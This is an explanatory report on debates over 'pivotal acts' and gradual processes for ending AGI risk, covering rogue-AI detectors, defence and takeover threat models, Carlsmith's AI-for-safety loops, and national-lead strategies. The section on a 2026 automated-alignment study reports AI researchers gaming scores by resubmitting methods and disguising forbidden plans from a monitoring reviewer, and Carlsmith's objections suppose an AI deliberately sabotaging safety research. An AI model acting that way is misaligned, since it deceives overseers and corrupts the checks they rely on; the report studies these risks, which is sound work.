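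In the first comment on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Yudkowsky challenged Critch to define "way more secure". He asked whether it meant that AGIs better than any human at security would rewrite every system and protect it even against attacks on the physical memory chips. He then asked about the world dictatorship that would run the emitters. Somebody would have to monitor every computer on Earth, he argued, and some countries would refuse. He asked what violence those countries would suffer, whether drones would kill leaders who opposed the plan, and who would control the drones. He had chosen the phrase "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening such plans are, and he argued that an immune system sounds milder only because Critch had left out the frightening parts.

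This is a fair criticism of the example. Critch claimed that a process would be safer than an act, and nobody can check that without knowing how the process would deal with a country that refuses to take part. But the questions do not show that every process needs a dictatorship. States that jointly enforce a rule on one another differ from a single company that enforces it on all of them, even if both use force. People who later proposed an international halt to AGI development had to say in much more detail who would inspect what.

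Two readers discussed a more technical difficulty at length. One, who had spent a career on hardware and software systems, thought Yudkowsky had exaggerated the danger from attacks on memory chips. These attacks work only when many conditions are met, and the reader knew of none outside research in the eight years since their discovery. Engineers can already make a simple device almost impossible to hack by giving it one fixed program and no way to run anything else.

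A system that looks for rogue AIs cannot be that simple, because it has to read whatever traffic the AI sends. The reader sketched a design in which many separate computers inspect the traffic. Each can send only a fixed form of alert to a central machine that has no internet connection. The central machine detects when a computer stops signalling that it is working, and people review every alert before anything happens. The system may still fail to recognise a rogue AI, and the reader doubted that "evidence of a rogue AI" described any particular behaviour.

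The other reader saw four possibilities, each with its own problem:

- If the detector is inaccurate and quick to act, it shuts down computers everywhere.
- If it is inaccurate and slow to act, a rogue AI can escape notice.
- If it is accurate and nobody ever updates it, its makers must have solved a very hard problem perfectly at the first attempt.
- If it is accurate because people keep updating it, a rogue AI can attack the people who write the updates.

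False alarms would be a serious problem even for a very good detector. If it watches a billion computers and wrongly flags one in a million each year, the emitters will destroy a thousand machines a year by mistake, about three a day. Some will be in hospitals, and some may be in countries that regard the pulse as an act of war.

Another commenter wanted the debate to move from acts and processes to outcomes. If only the rescuers have the hardware to build an AGI, people can easily see why the world is safe from AGI and imagine how an act might bring that about. The commenter knew of no equally concrete outcome that a process could achieve. Sharing the work among many institutions doesn't help if they have no effective action to take.

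Another objection was that a company's attitude toward pivotal acts hardly matters, because once it has an aligned AGI, it can ask whether a pivotal act is a good idea and the AGI will persuade it to choose correctly. One reply was that a pivotal process might succeed earlier, so that nobody builds an AGI until alignment is solved. The objection also overlooks the years before the AGI exists, when rivals will react to what the company seems to intend and will have no reason to trust the advice of a machine that hasn't been built.

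### Whether to talk about pivotal acts

Rob Bensinger was glad that Critch had brought pivotal processes into the discussion, but feared that Critch was making pivotal acts disreputable. Bensinger wanted people to look for pivotal acts less destructive than burning the processors and easier to align. His example resembles Arbital's fifty copied researchers, except that thousands of copies monitor AGI projects around the world and intervene locally before anything dangerous happens.

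Bensinger would choose a process if the search showed that it was most likely to succeed. He did not want to restrict the search to processes from the start, partly because extra steps and participants cause delay and make a plan's flaws harder to see. He expected that once a group learned how to build an AGI, somebody would destroy the world within a few years unless an act or a process prevented it, and that careful groups would already be slower than careless ones. He thought that slowing the whole field might help, but that slowing only the careful group, just when it was trying to align its AGI, would be suicidal.

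He thought Critch's use of "safer" combined two meanings. Early in the Covid pandemic, American regulators kept new tests off the market, which made it less likely that a faulty test would hurt somebody, but the lack of tests did far more harm. Similarly, a rule against pivotal acts might prevent the group that follows it from causing a disaster while making it more likely that someone else causes one.

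Bensinger also argued that people who think pivotal acts are probably unnecessary should still want them discussed. If there is a 10% chance that humanity will need one, he reasoned, a taboo on discussing them means giving up on survival in those cases. But the taboo could also improve the odds in the other 90% of cases. Suppose it lowers the chance of survival from 20% to 10% if an act is needed, an overall loss of one percentage point. If it also makes laboratories trust one another more, and so raises the chance of survival by two points when no act is needed, the overall gain of 1.8 points outweighs the loss. Bensinger would reject these figures, because he thought that most of humanity's hope lay in somebody carrying out a pivotal act.

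Critch's argument mostly concerns laboratories that intend to attack their rivals, and people can discuss an act without intending to carry it out. Outsiders may find this distinction hard to see. As another reader observed, officials and companies may stop cooperating with AI safety researchers in general if many of them favour pivotal acts. Open discussion at least lets critics find the flaws in a plan, whereas a group that plans in private might first learn of them at the last minute.

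### Steering without a decisive event

Jan Kulveit, another AI safety researcher, thought that talk of pivotal acts made people overlook a large class of solutions. He had earlier compared AI safety to the safety of a nuclear power station in the argument under Arnold's post. Replying to Bensinger under *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he gave the example of a process that persuades 20% of AI developers each year to take safety seriously. If it persuades 20% of the remaining developers every year, it will have reached two-thirds of them after five years and 89% after ten, without any single year being decisive. As with Christiano's many small measures, the remaining danger comes from the developers the process never reaches.

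Kulveit preferred to think about the forces that shape what developers do. Companies want profits, engineers share a culture, and researchers adopt a theory if it helps them build things. He thought that as systems became more powerful, developers would more likely than not pursue parts of alignment for their own reasons, because aligned systems work better. He did not claim that this would be sufficient, but he thought such forces could become strong enough for a good outcome without any event that people would recognise as important at the time.

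Bensinger and Kulveit spent much of their exchange on why they disagreed. Kulveit noticed that people close to MIRI expected sudden changes in how AIs are built, in what an individual system can do, and in how humanity might be saved. He suspected that a single hidden intuition, that the world generally moves in jumps, caused all three expectations and led these people to arguments that supported it. He did not say that this made the arguments wrong.

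Bensinger denied having any such general view. He argued that AGI is an invention, so there must be a time when it does not work and a later time when it does. He compared it to the washing machine, which is not an improved chariot and which nobody expects to develop smoothly from one. Like Yudkowsky, he expected an AGI to be good at many things at once, since people learn physics, chemistry and biology with brains that did not evolve for any of them. If AGI is both sudden and dangerous, people will have to respond quickly, so his belief that a pivotal act is needed follows from his beliefs about AGI, not from a separate belief in decisive events.

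This reply is reasonable, but it does not settle how quickly an invention changes the world. The first aeroplane to fly was a sharp break from the past, yet aeroplanes took decades to transform travel and war. Kulveit could therefore accept everything Bensinger said about inventions and still expect people to have time to steer. Bensinger could answer that an AGI would change the world faster than most inventions because it can work on its own improvement.

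They also differed over how likely disaster is if nobody carries out a pivotal act. Suppose an act has a 40% chance of saving everyone and a 60% chance of killing everyone. Somebody who thinks humanity has a 5% chance of survival without it should be in favour, while somebody who puts the chance at 80% should be horrified. Kulveit thought this difference in estimates explained part of the disagreement. Bensinger objected that he did not see a pivotal act as a desperate gamble. He compared it to a particular key that fits a particular lock, and said the dispute was about whether the lock needs that kind of key.

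By the end, Kulveit gave acts planned as pivotal acts about a 2 to 5% chance of being the solution. Bensinger gave pivotal processes the same chance of being how the future is saved, if anything saves it. Bensinger proposed that each side publicly encourage people to take the other's approach seriously, while saying how unlikely it thought that approach was to work.

### The unilateralist's curse

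Even if a pivotal act would sometimes be right, a group could misjudge when. Several groups may be able to act, and if each decides for itself, one group's mistake is enough for a harmful act to go ahead. *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) shows that this makes harmful actions too common even if all the groups care only about the common good.

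Suppose that an action would do more harm than good, and that each of N groups has an independent probability p of wrongly judging it to be good. The chance that a single group avoids the mistake is 1 − p, so the chance that at least one group acts is

P = 1 − (1 − p)^N.

With five groups and a 10% chance of error, this is 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%. The right-hand column of the table shows the chance that the groups would act if they voted first and kept to the result.

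| Groups able to act | One group is enough | A majority vote decides |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 27% | 2.8% |
| 5 | 41% | 0.9% |
| 9 | 61% | 0.09% |

The most optimistic group decides for everyone, and the most optimistic of several estimates is usually too high, even though no group is biased in favour of acting. The unilateralist's curse is named after the winner's curse in auctions, where the winner may have paid too much because everybody else thought the item was worth less (Armstrong 2016, *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*).

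Thomas Austin, a wealthy landowner in Australia, imported a dozen or two rabbits in 1859 because he thought a few could do little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. A hypothetical case in the paper is closer to a pivotal act. Twenty advanced countries can each cool the whole planet by releasing particles into the air. Nineteen decide against it, but the twentieth thinks the benefits outweigh the drawbacks and cools the planet for all of them.

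The formula assumes that the groups make their mistakes independently. If they have all read the same essays, they may be right or wrong together. If all five groups always agree, the chance of a mistaken act stays at 10%, and voting does not reduce it. If only one laboratory has an AGI, the curse does not apply, but that laboratory still has a 10% chance of error.

A supporter of pivotal acts can use the same reasoning to argue for them. If five developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly believing that their AGI is safe to switch on, there is a 41% chance that at least one of them switches on an unsafe AGI, which is the danger a pivotal act is meant to end. The curse is therefore a reason to want somebody to restrain the most optimistic developer, and also to fear that the most optimistic group attempting this will do it badly.

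Bostrom and colleagues proposed a principle of conformity, under which a group that could act alone should become less willing to do so, by enough to cancel the curse. The groups might share their evidence and reasoning, or they might obey a law, a vote or another collective decision even when they think it wrong. They could also correct for the curse without communicating, if each group asks what it should believe if every other group has judged the action less favourably, and requires a higher estimate before it acts. In the paper's example, the groups' errors are typically as large as the real differences in value between actions. If only one group can act, it should do so on any estimate above zero. If two groups can act, each should wait for an estimate 0.54 standard deviations above zero, and if four can act, each should wait for an estimate one standard deviation above zero.

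The forum post *rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* argues that the unilateralist's curse affects only groups that trust their first estimate. However, a laboratory with a secret AGI may not know how many others could act, so it cannot easily work out how cautious to be.

Voting raises the question of who should vote. Bostrom and colleagues point out that people who thought an initiative harmful may never have developed the ability to carry it out. A vote among those who can act would leave them out and exaggerate the support for acting. This is a serious problem for AGI, because many who consider it too dangerous will have declined to build it. Bostrom and colleagues suggest that the vote might have to include everyone the decision affects, which for a pivotal act means everyone alive.

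The curse also works in reverse when an action needs everybody's consent, because one group that wrongly judges it harmful can stop it. If five states must all agree to a beneficial plan and each has a 10% chance of wrongly refusing, they will fail to agree 41% of the time. Critch's pivotal process avoids the overconfidence of a single actor but runs into this problem if every participant is essential. It works better if most of the emitters can still function when one country has installed none.

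History seems to count against the principle of conformity. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, secret documents about the Vietnam War, although most people with access to them presumably thought that nobody should. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that much progress has come from people who ignored their contemporaries, a concession that *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* emphasises. But Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures. They also suggest that earlier societies were too deferential for other reasons, so that the curse pushed them towards a better balance.

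The historical record is a poor guide to pivotal acts in any case, because humanity survived all the failures. A group that misjudges its AGI could kill everyone, which Ellsberg could not have done by being wrong. Someone who expects everyone to die unless a group acts will reply that caution could be just as fatal.

### Leaving the future to others

A group that succeeded would have great power over everyone else, even if its judgement had been perfect. Nate Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, discussed how it should use that power. People often asked him whether a small part of humanity should have so much control. He answered that a competent worldwide collaboration would be better, but that none exists, so the task falls to whoever is in a position to prevent the catastrophe. He favoured more modest efforts at international cooperation, and thought some of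 them might succeed.

Soares nevertheless considered it morally essential that the small group not decide how the future goes. If the ancient Romans had permanently fixed their values, we would still be living by those values, and he thought it would be just as tragic to fix ours. He wanted the group to do only what is necessary to stop people from destroying themselves with AGI, then hand the larger questions to some process that lets people go on learning and changing their minds. MIRI's 2017 list included the same stable period, but Soares gave more attention to the temptations facing the people who bring it about.

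He was fairly optimistic about this part of the problem. He argued that anyone able to align an AGI well enough to end the danger would have to be unusually competent and sane, and that such people would tend to see why they should not impose their own opinions. All the serious alignment researchers he knew of were trying to avoid doing so.

One reader objected that no neutral process exists. People's moral ideas agree fairly well about familiar situations, but may diverge when applied to a future in which almost anything is possible. Somebody must choose how to combine them and whose reflections to follow, and any choice will favour some values over others. The reader thought this was acceptable as long as people admitted it.

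Bensinger replied that Soares had never meant to do without human values, only to avoid favouring the operators' present values over other people's, or over the values people would hold if they understood more. He guessed that the method would need few or no arbitrary choices on the most important moral questions. Neither of them could test this guess, which matters most for questions on which thoughtful people still disagree, such as how to weigh suffering against happiness.

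To stop the danger, the group also has to decide, without waiting for a long period of reflection, what research to forbid, how closely to watch people, and what to do about a government that resists. It must remain strong enough to enforce those decisions and then be willing to give up its power. Soares based his confidence in that willingness on the alignment researchers he knew, but the first AGI may belong to a company's directors or to a state.

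## 2022 to 2026: ending the danger by steps, with AI research and defence

Soares would have a small group take enormous power and then give it up. If many trusted AI systems could together end the acute risk period without any one decisive act, no group would need that much power. Christiano had sketched this possibility in his reply to *AGI Ruin*. Later writers worked out what such systems would do, including alignment research, defence against attack, and watching for dangerous projects. They hoped that each round of this work would make it safe to use somewhat more capable systems in the next.

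### A company and an agency

Holden Karnofsky, then co-chief executive of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, approached the problem through a "nearcast", which assumes that the decisive events happen in a world much like today's. His *Nearcast-based deployment problem analysis* (Karnofsky, 2022) describes an imaginary company, Magma, that could build "transformative AI", roughly what this report calls AGI, within a year. Magma has between six months and two years to take special precautions before anyone else is likely to deploy a comparable system. An imaginary agency, IAIA, tracks such projects and acts against dangerous ones. IAIA could be anything from a charity that inspects companies with their permission to a body set up by treaty.

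Magma could cause a catastrophe by deploying a misaligned system. It could also wait too long and let a less careful developer deploy one, which Karnofsky calls "inaction risk". He divides the story into three phases:

| Phase | Situation | Magma's main tasks | IAIA's main tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No AI is both very powerful and reliably aligned | Work on alignment, prevent theft of its AI, make deals with rivals, publish evidence about the risks | Monitor companies, promote good security, spread the evidence |
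| 2 | Magma has such an AI, but others may still deploy misaligned ones | Use aligned AI for defence, offer others cheaper ways to align theirs, stay ahead | Use Magma's AI to find and counter dangerous projects |
| 3 | Misaligned AI is no longer a serious threat anywhere | Help people become more capable and more concerned for one another | The same, while people may still misuse AI to seize power |

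The deals in the first phase could go as far as mergers. If rival companies owned shares in Magma, they would profit from its success and have less reason to race it. Evidence of danger could influence even developers who refused any deal, since a careless company may still change its training methods once it learns how they go wrong. But evidence that an AI system is dangerous often also shows that it is powerful, which may encourage readers to build one. Karnofsky therefore wanted Magma and IAIA to share some findings only with cautious developers, though he left open how to decide who is cautious.

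Karnofsky hoped that safe systems would gain a growing advantage in the second phase. People would adopt them widely because they seemed safe, and the revenue would fund more research, which the systems would help carry out. If this failed, IAIA might ask governments to suppress dangerous projects by any means necessary, including cyberattacks and threats of military force. In the worst case, he thought, Magma might even have to run a real risk of deploying a misaligned AI because others were about to deploy something worse. He called this a true last resort and wanted a high bar for it, since anyone in that position may be biased towards thinking the world is better off if they act first.

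Karnofsky's plan ends in something close to a pivotal act if everything else fails. It differs from Yudkowsky's mainly in trying gentler measures first and leaving the use of force to governments. It assumes that Magma and IAIA are competent and well-meaning and that they trust each other, which Karnofsky admitted was relatively rosy.

*Discussing how to align transformative AI if it's developed*, a forum post that extends the nearcast, gives two people's estimates of the chance that Magma avoids an existential catastrophe caused by AI, 25% and 56%. The more pessimistic person thought that doubling the effort to reduce the risk would change it by only about 3% of its size, from 75% to about 73%. The other expected a change of 0.4%. These are personal guesses with wide ranges, but if they are even roughly right, more effort of the same kind would help Magma very little.

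### Defence against attack

The second phase relies on defence. The Alignment Forum's *Pivotal Acts* page lists two of the conversations between Ngo and Yudkowsky and an essay by the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes, *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* If well-behaved AGIs cannot protect everyone from a rogue one, someone has to stop careless developers before they build one.

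*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives two reasons to fear that attack has the advantage. The first is that defensive AI must obey the law, which a rogue AI can ignore. For example, a defender cannot legally break into a stranger's computer to delete a rogue AI hiding there. The second is that a rogue AI has to win in only one area, if winning there is enough for a takeover, while the defenders must hold all of them.

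Suppose there are five such areas, including hacking and engineered disease, and the defence in each stops 95% of attacks. The chance that all five hold against a simultaneous attack is 0.95^5, or about 77%. If each area instead has three independent layers of defence, and each layer misses 10% of attacks, only one attack in a thousand gets through in a given area, and the chance that all five hold rises to 99.5%. But if the layers share a weakness, perhaps because copies of the same AI run all of them, three layers may be no better than one, which would lower the chance to 59%. Even at 99.5%, the chance of surviving a hundred independent attacks is only about 61%.

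The post recommends layered defence but concludes that the balance remains uncertain, so a world with many AGIs might face an existential threat even if somebody had solved alignment. *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, a forum post from 2024, is more pessimistic. Its author expects that the first AGIs will take orders from whoever controls them, and that as self-improving AGIs spread, somebody vicious will eventually order one to strike first. After discussion, the author added that this danger now seemed so obvious that the first groups with AGI would probably attempt a pivotal act, even a risky one, before the technology spread.

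Defences also have to work against future AIs that may be unlike today's. *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* covers Byrnes's high estimate of the chance of doom and his expectation that the next generation of AI will be "qualitatively different" and work more like a brain. The interviewer approached him after noticing that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had become surprisingly capable while remaining friendly and willing to accept correction. If a new kind of AI is on the way, that good behaviour is weaker evidence about what defenders will face.

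### Two feedback loops

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gave the gradual view its fullest statement in two essays of 2025. In *Paths and waystations*, Carlsmith describes each developer by two levels. The capability frontier is the most powerful AI it has built or deployed so far, and the safety range is the most powerful AI it could build or deploy safely. The developer must keep the first below the second, and three "security factors" help it do so:

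- safety progress, which extends the safety range;
- risk evaluation, which tells the developer where the limit is;
- capability restraint, which keeps the developer from crossing it.

He compares this to exploring a dark cave whose walls have patches of slime that release poison gas when touched. Safety progress is a heat lamp that melts the slime harmlessly, risk evaluation is a flashlight, and capability restraint is the explorers' ability to stand still until the lamp has melted the slime.

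The second essay, *AI for AI safety*, adds the use of AI labour. AI that helps with AI research can speed up capability growth, and the more capable systems then speed it up further. Carlsmith wants a second feedback loop, in which people use safe systems to improve the security factors, which lets them use more capable systems safely. This safety loop must either outpace the capability loop or restrain it.

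Suppose the capability frontier stands at 100 and the safety range at 150, in invented units. If capability grows by 10% a month and the safety range by 5%, the frontier passes the safety range after nearly nine months. It never does if AI labour raises the safety range's growth to 10% a month, or if restraint slows capability growth to 5%.

AI might help with restraint as well as research. It could negotiate between states, design better ways to verify an agreement, or forecast what a new system will do. It might also prove that large amounts of software are secure, so that a rogue AI has fewer computers to break into. Carlsmith thinks the most important use is automated alignment research, in which AI systems propose ideas, run experiments and interpret the results.

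He contrasts all this with pivotal acts. Many actions by many people and AI systems could together make the world safe, though none would do so alone, and he calls the combination a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts". He also objects that talk of saving the world assumes it is doomed by default.

One reader complained that the essays classify people's worries about AI instead of AI itself, and asked whose capability frontier and whose safety range matter, since humanity's survival depends on everyone's. Carlsmith had said in *Paths and waystations* that a careless developer can ruin a careful one's work, but his diagrams concern a single developer, and Yudkowsky expects the plan to fail at the step from one developer to many. The two loops also may not be equally strong. A more capable AI is a better tool for building the next one whether or not anybody cares about safety, but the safety loop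 works only as long as people keep assigning AI to it. Carlsmith notes that the safety loop would also stall if capability stopped improving, because researchers would get no better AI to work with.

### The useful window

This plan depends on timing. Carlsmith's "sweet spot" is the period when AI can radically improve the security factors but human precautions still prevent it from disempowering humanity. He thinks this may be the best time to slow down, because researchers would have less help from AI during an earlier pause and would be working with systems that could take over during a later one. He admits that earlier restraint might make later restraint easier, and that people are right to distrust anyone who promises to race ahead until AI is almost too dangerous and then slow down.

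The length of the window depends on its width and on the speed of progress. If AI becomes dangerous at W times the capability at which it becomes useful, and capability doubles every d months, the window lasts

d × log₂ W months.

With W = 4, the window lasts a year if there is a doubling every six months, and four months if there is a doubling every two months. Precautions that doubled W would add one doubling time, and halving the speed of progress would double the window's length. If W is one or less, there is no window, as someone who denies that weak pivotal acts exist might expect.

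*Six Thoughts on AI Safety* argues that a clear gap is unlikely between AI that can do expert research by itself and powerful AI agents working throughout the economy. It also argues that an AI scientist is unlikely to discover one brilliant idea that makes AI safe. Safety will probably come instead, it argues, from many imperfect layers of protection and a lot of routine work, both before and after each system is deployed.

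Carlsmith lists three basic objections to his own plan. People may be unable to tell whether an AI's safety research is good, and so be unable to train it to do that research well. A power-seeking AI may deliberately do bad safety research while doing good work on capabilities. Finally, any AI able to help may already be able to take over. Even if none of these is true, the abilities needed for safety research may arrive later than those needed for capability research, and companies may not invest enough in safety research.

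Carlsmith does not expect the window to last forever. If people go on to build superintelligence, they will probably reach a point where AI could disempower humanity and people have to rely on it choosing not to. He calls this the "spicy zone". By then, researchers must know how to give an AI the right motives, so the work done during the window has to prepare for conditions that do not yet exist.

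### How much time a limited AI buys

An AI could be safe because its makers allow it to do only a few well-defined things, one of which might be to stop every competing AGI project. People might still have less time than they want to decide what a much more powerful AI should aim for, because those in charge can be in a hurry for reasons other than competition. A government may fear losing the next election, and old people may demand a cure for ageing before they die. If such pressures lead to the launch of the more powerful AI after five years, people will have had only those five years to decide.

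Suppose they choose an AI that adjusts everyone's wishes so that nobody's count for too much, then adds them up, and the method has a flaw that nobody notices. The AI might give people very long, happy lives while slowly persuading each generation to have fewer successors, until humanity died out contentedly after a few dozen generations. The limited AI would not warn anyone about the flaw if its makers had kept it away from such questions for safety.

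Stopping the rivals would still count as pivotal if it greatly raised the chance of a good future, because Arbital's definition does not require an act to buy ample time. But MIRI's hope for a long stable period depends on institutions as well as on the AI, and there might be strong pressure to end that period early. This is a reason to work on the choice of final goals now. The thousands of small improvements that Carlsmith imagines would also leave that choice open, and competition between developers would add to the hurry.

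### An experiment with automated alignment researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic and its collaborators published a test of the kind of AI labour that Carlsmith values most. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) studied ten familiar faults of language models, including deception, flattery, power seeking and making up facts. For each fault, five AI researchers, all powered by Claude Opus 4.8, worked in parallel on a small model with two to seven billion parameters.

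Each AI researcher read earlier work, chose a training method, described it in a short paper and wrote the code. Another copy of Claude checked the code for rule-breaking. The researcher then trained the model for about 30 minutes on a single processor, received a score and tried again, for up to 48 hours. It could not copy the answers of a stronger model or see the test questions.

The score measured how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour the method closed, using a geometric mean over three to five tests. A method that closed half the gap on three tests and none on a fourth would therefore score zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 37.5%. Methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities did not count.

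For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model on a test that the AI researchers had never seen. The methods chosen for further study also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. In simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour, models trained with these methods did better than the untrained model in almost every case. But the improvement was partial. In additional runs on flattery, for example, the full system closed only 23% to 29% of the gap.

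Chen and colleagues also paid 28 people with experience in AI safety to spend up to eight hours each devising a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the faults, and the best AI method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison favours the AI because the people could not test and revise their ideas, and because the best of about 150 AI methods for each fault was compared with the best of about four human ideas. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random noise, the best of 150 would typically score about 2.6 standard deviations above average, and the best of four about one. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct comparison.

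An AI researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, so five of them working for 48 hours cost $960, not counting the processors. One human researcher working for eight hours at the study's rate of $150 an hour costs $1,200. Starting the AI from a human idea did not improve its results, which suggests that people do not need to choose the AI's direction on problems of this kind, although they still chose the faults and the tests.

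In a smaller experiment, the weaker model Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. It could create training data but not new methods. With about 2,400 examples, it raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released after its full alignment training. This is a small example of Carlsmith's safety loop, in which one system helps to align a more capable one. The 65% may overstate the result, because the simulated conversations were the target of the training here, while in the main experiment they were an independent test.

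Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of these, the AI resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance. In eight, it tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. No known cheat became the reported method for any fault. The 2.4% includes only cheating the monitor caught, and Chen and colleagues say their AI researchers were not trying hard to avoid detection.

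All these figures come from the developer of the AI under study, and the AI also served as monitor and confirmed the cheating. Chen and colleagues published their code and tests, so other groups can repeat much of the main experiment, though the experiment on the early version of Opus is harder to repeat.

### Whether AI research is speeding itself up

Cheap alignment research helps only if AI capability does not grow out of control in the meantime. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, September 2026), whose lead author works at the evaluation group METR, examines whether AI contributes enough to AI research that capability would keep growing ever faster even if nobody added researchers or computers.

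In the loop they study, better algorithms produce more capable AI, which helps researchers find better algorithms. They describe each link by its elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity caused by a 1% change in another. The strength of the loop is the product of three numbers:

(better algorithms per unit of research effort) × (research effort per unit of capability) × (capability per unit of better algorithms).

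The acceleration sustains itself if the product exceeds one. Capability is measured on Epoch AI's Epoch Capabilities Index, where Claude Sonnet 5 scores 156 and the early version of Opus 4.8 scores 158. Making algorithms 1% more efficient adds about 0.065 points, so the last number is about 6.5. If the first number is about one, meaning that 1% more effort eventually makes algorithms 1% more efficient, each extra point must raise research productivity by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%.

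Cunningham and colleagues put the threshold at 15% and estimate that the figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. The ratio of the two gives the loop a strength of about 0.6, so they conclude that AI progress is probably not yet sustaining its own acceleration. Even so, a loop of that strength multiplies the effect of added people and computers. In a simple version of their model, an initial improvement leads to a further 0.6 of an improvement, then 0.36, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − 0.6), or 2.5.

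| Gain in research productivity per point of capability | Strength of the loop | Total effect of one improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.2 | 1.25 |
| 9% (estimate for 2026) | 0.6 | 2.5 |
| 12% | 0.8 | 5 |
| 15% (threshold) | 1 | No limit |

The effect grows quickly as the loop approaches the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the 9% has been rising. They call their estimate a back-of-the-envelope calculation, and much of the evidence on how AI helps researchers is self-reported. Technical workers in a METR survey said that AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive, while Anthropic's report on its model Claude Mythos Preview gives a figure of roughly four times. Anthropic staff also report that each of its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though this doesn't show that discoveries increased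 at the same rate. Nobody outside the companies knows how much they spend on running AI for research, which is one of the most important inputs to the calculation.

A shortage of computing power could also weaken the loop. According to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, about 90% of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went on experiments, and 10% on final training runs. Even a thousand AI researchers would have to wait for computers to test their ideas on. Alignment research could suffer more from this than capability research. Chen and colleagues could make hundreds of attempts because each experiment took half an hour, but they warn that harder faults may appear only when an AI works for days, and that progress on alignment may then fall behind progress on capability, which is easier to measure.

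### What this means for weak pivotal acts

Yudkowsky had told Ngo that an AI able to speed up alignment research would need dangerous abilities. Claude Opus 4.8 has written AI code and found ways to make small models less deceptive, under supervision and without any catastrophe. This counts against the view that an AI must be able to kill everyone before it can do useful alignment research. It does not count against the weaker claim that no such AI can carry out a pivotal act. A method that makes a model flatter its users less does not stop a careless laboratory from building an AGI without using that method.

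Chen and colleagues also chose faults that people already understand and can measure. Yudkowsky mainly fears faults that first appear when an AI is powerful enough to act on them, when a failed test could be fatal. No benchmark measures a fault that nobody has seen, so the AI researchers would have no score to improve. As a partial remedy, the paper proposes training a model to predict the faults of each generation of AI from what researchers knew about the one before. Researchers could check the method on past generations, and repeated success would be better evidence for the gradual view than further gains on known faults. The first AI that could disempower humanity would still be a new case.

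The paper also does not test whether AI can help people defend themselves, detect secret projects or persuade governments, although Karnofsky and Carlsmith rely on all three. Experiments inside one company cannot show whether such steps would affect developers who do not want to take part.

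## 2024 to 2026: plans for a decisive national lead, and their critics

In 2006 Yudkowsky imagined the decisive first mover as one project with enough talent and money. In 2024 several influential writers gave that role to the United States and its allies, usually without using the word "pivotal". Much like Yudkowsky, they reasoned that whoever first builds a superintelligence can decide what happens next, so the right people must be first and must use their lead to make the world safe. A company cannot force an unwilling foreign rival to take part in its safety measures, but a state can apply pressure with spies, sanctions and missiles. However, the main rival of the United States and its allies is China, a nuclear-armed state that can see the attempt coming.

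### A government project

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the 165-page essay *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead* online in June 2024. According to Fortune (2025), to most people he seemed to appear overnight. He expects AI to take over AI research, superintelligence to follow soon after, and a century of military progress to take less than a decade.

In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner thinks that a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead in the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the coalition in troops and tanks, but the coalition's technology was 20 to 30 years ahead. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost at least 20,000 people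 and over 3,000 tanks.

Iraq had no nuclear weapons, so the comparison leaves out the hardest part. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* notes that an attacker who wants to disarm a nuclear power must destroy all of its weapons. If the defender has 200 launchers and the attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one, the attacker destroys them all only 13% of the time (0.99^200). At 99.9% each, the chance is 82%. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to reach that level of reliability with sensors that find submarines, tiny drones that sabotage missiles, and thousands of interceptors for each missile that gets through. The AI Frontiers article adds that a country with an AI lead could build all this cheaply, and too quickly for the other side to develop countermeasures. This is possible, but much harder than defeating a tank army.

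In "The Project", part IV of *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner predicts that the American government will take charge of AGI by 2027 or 2028. He expects the leading laboratories to merge more or less voluntarily and a few hundred researchers to move to a secure site. He calls this mainly a forecast, but he also thinks it is the only sane option. He argues that startups cannot keep Chinese spies from stealing their models, and he does not want a chief executive to command what amounts to a weapon of mass destruction.

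He has three uses for the lead. The project could "cash in" part of it by slowing down at a dangerous moment to work on alignment. Once the United States was clearly going to win, it would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits if China accepted safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology. The project would also enforce those limits on others and shut down any rogue superintelligence that resulted from someone else's carelessness.

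The first use requires a long lead. One of Aschenbrenner's examples is a six-month delay in the middle of the intelligence explosion. That delay alone would use up nearly all of the lead over Chinese developers that ChinaTalk estimated for 2026. Aschenbrenner hopes for a two-year lead and thinks a two-month lead would leave no room for safety.

### The entente

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei proposed an "entente", a coalition of democracies that would secure its supply of chips, build powerful AI quickly, and deny chips and chip-making equipment to its adversaries. The coalition would then use AI to gain military superiority and offer AI's benefits to any country that supported it. As more countries joined, the remaining adversaries would grow isolated, until they too were better off giving up the competition than continuing it.

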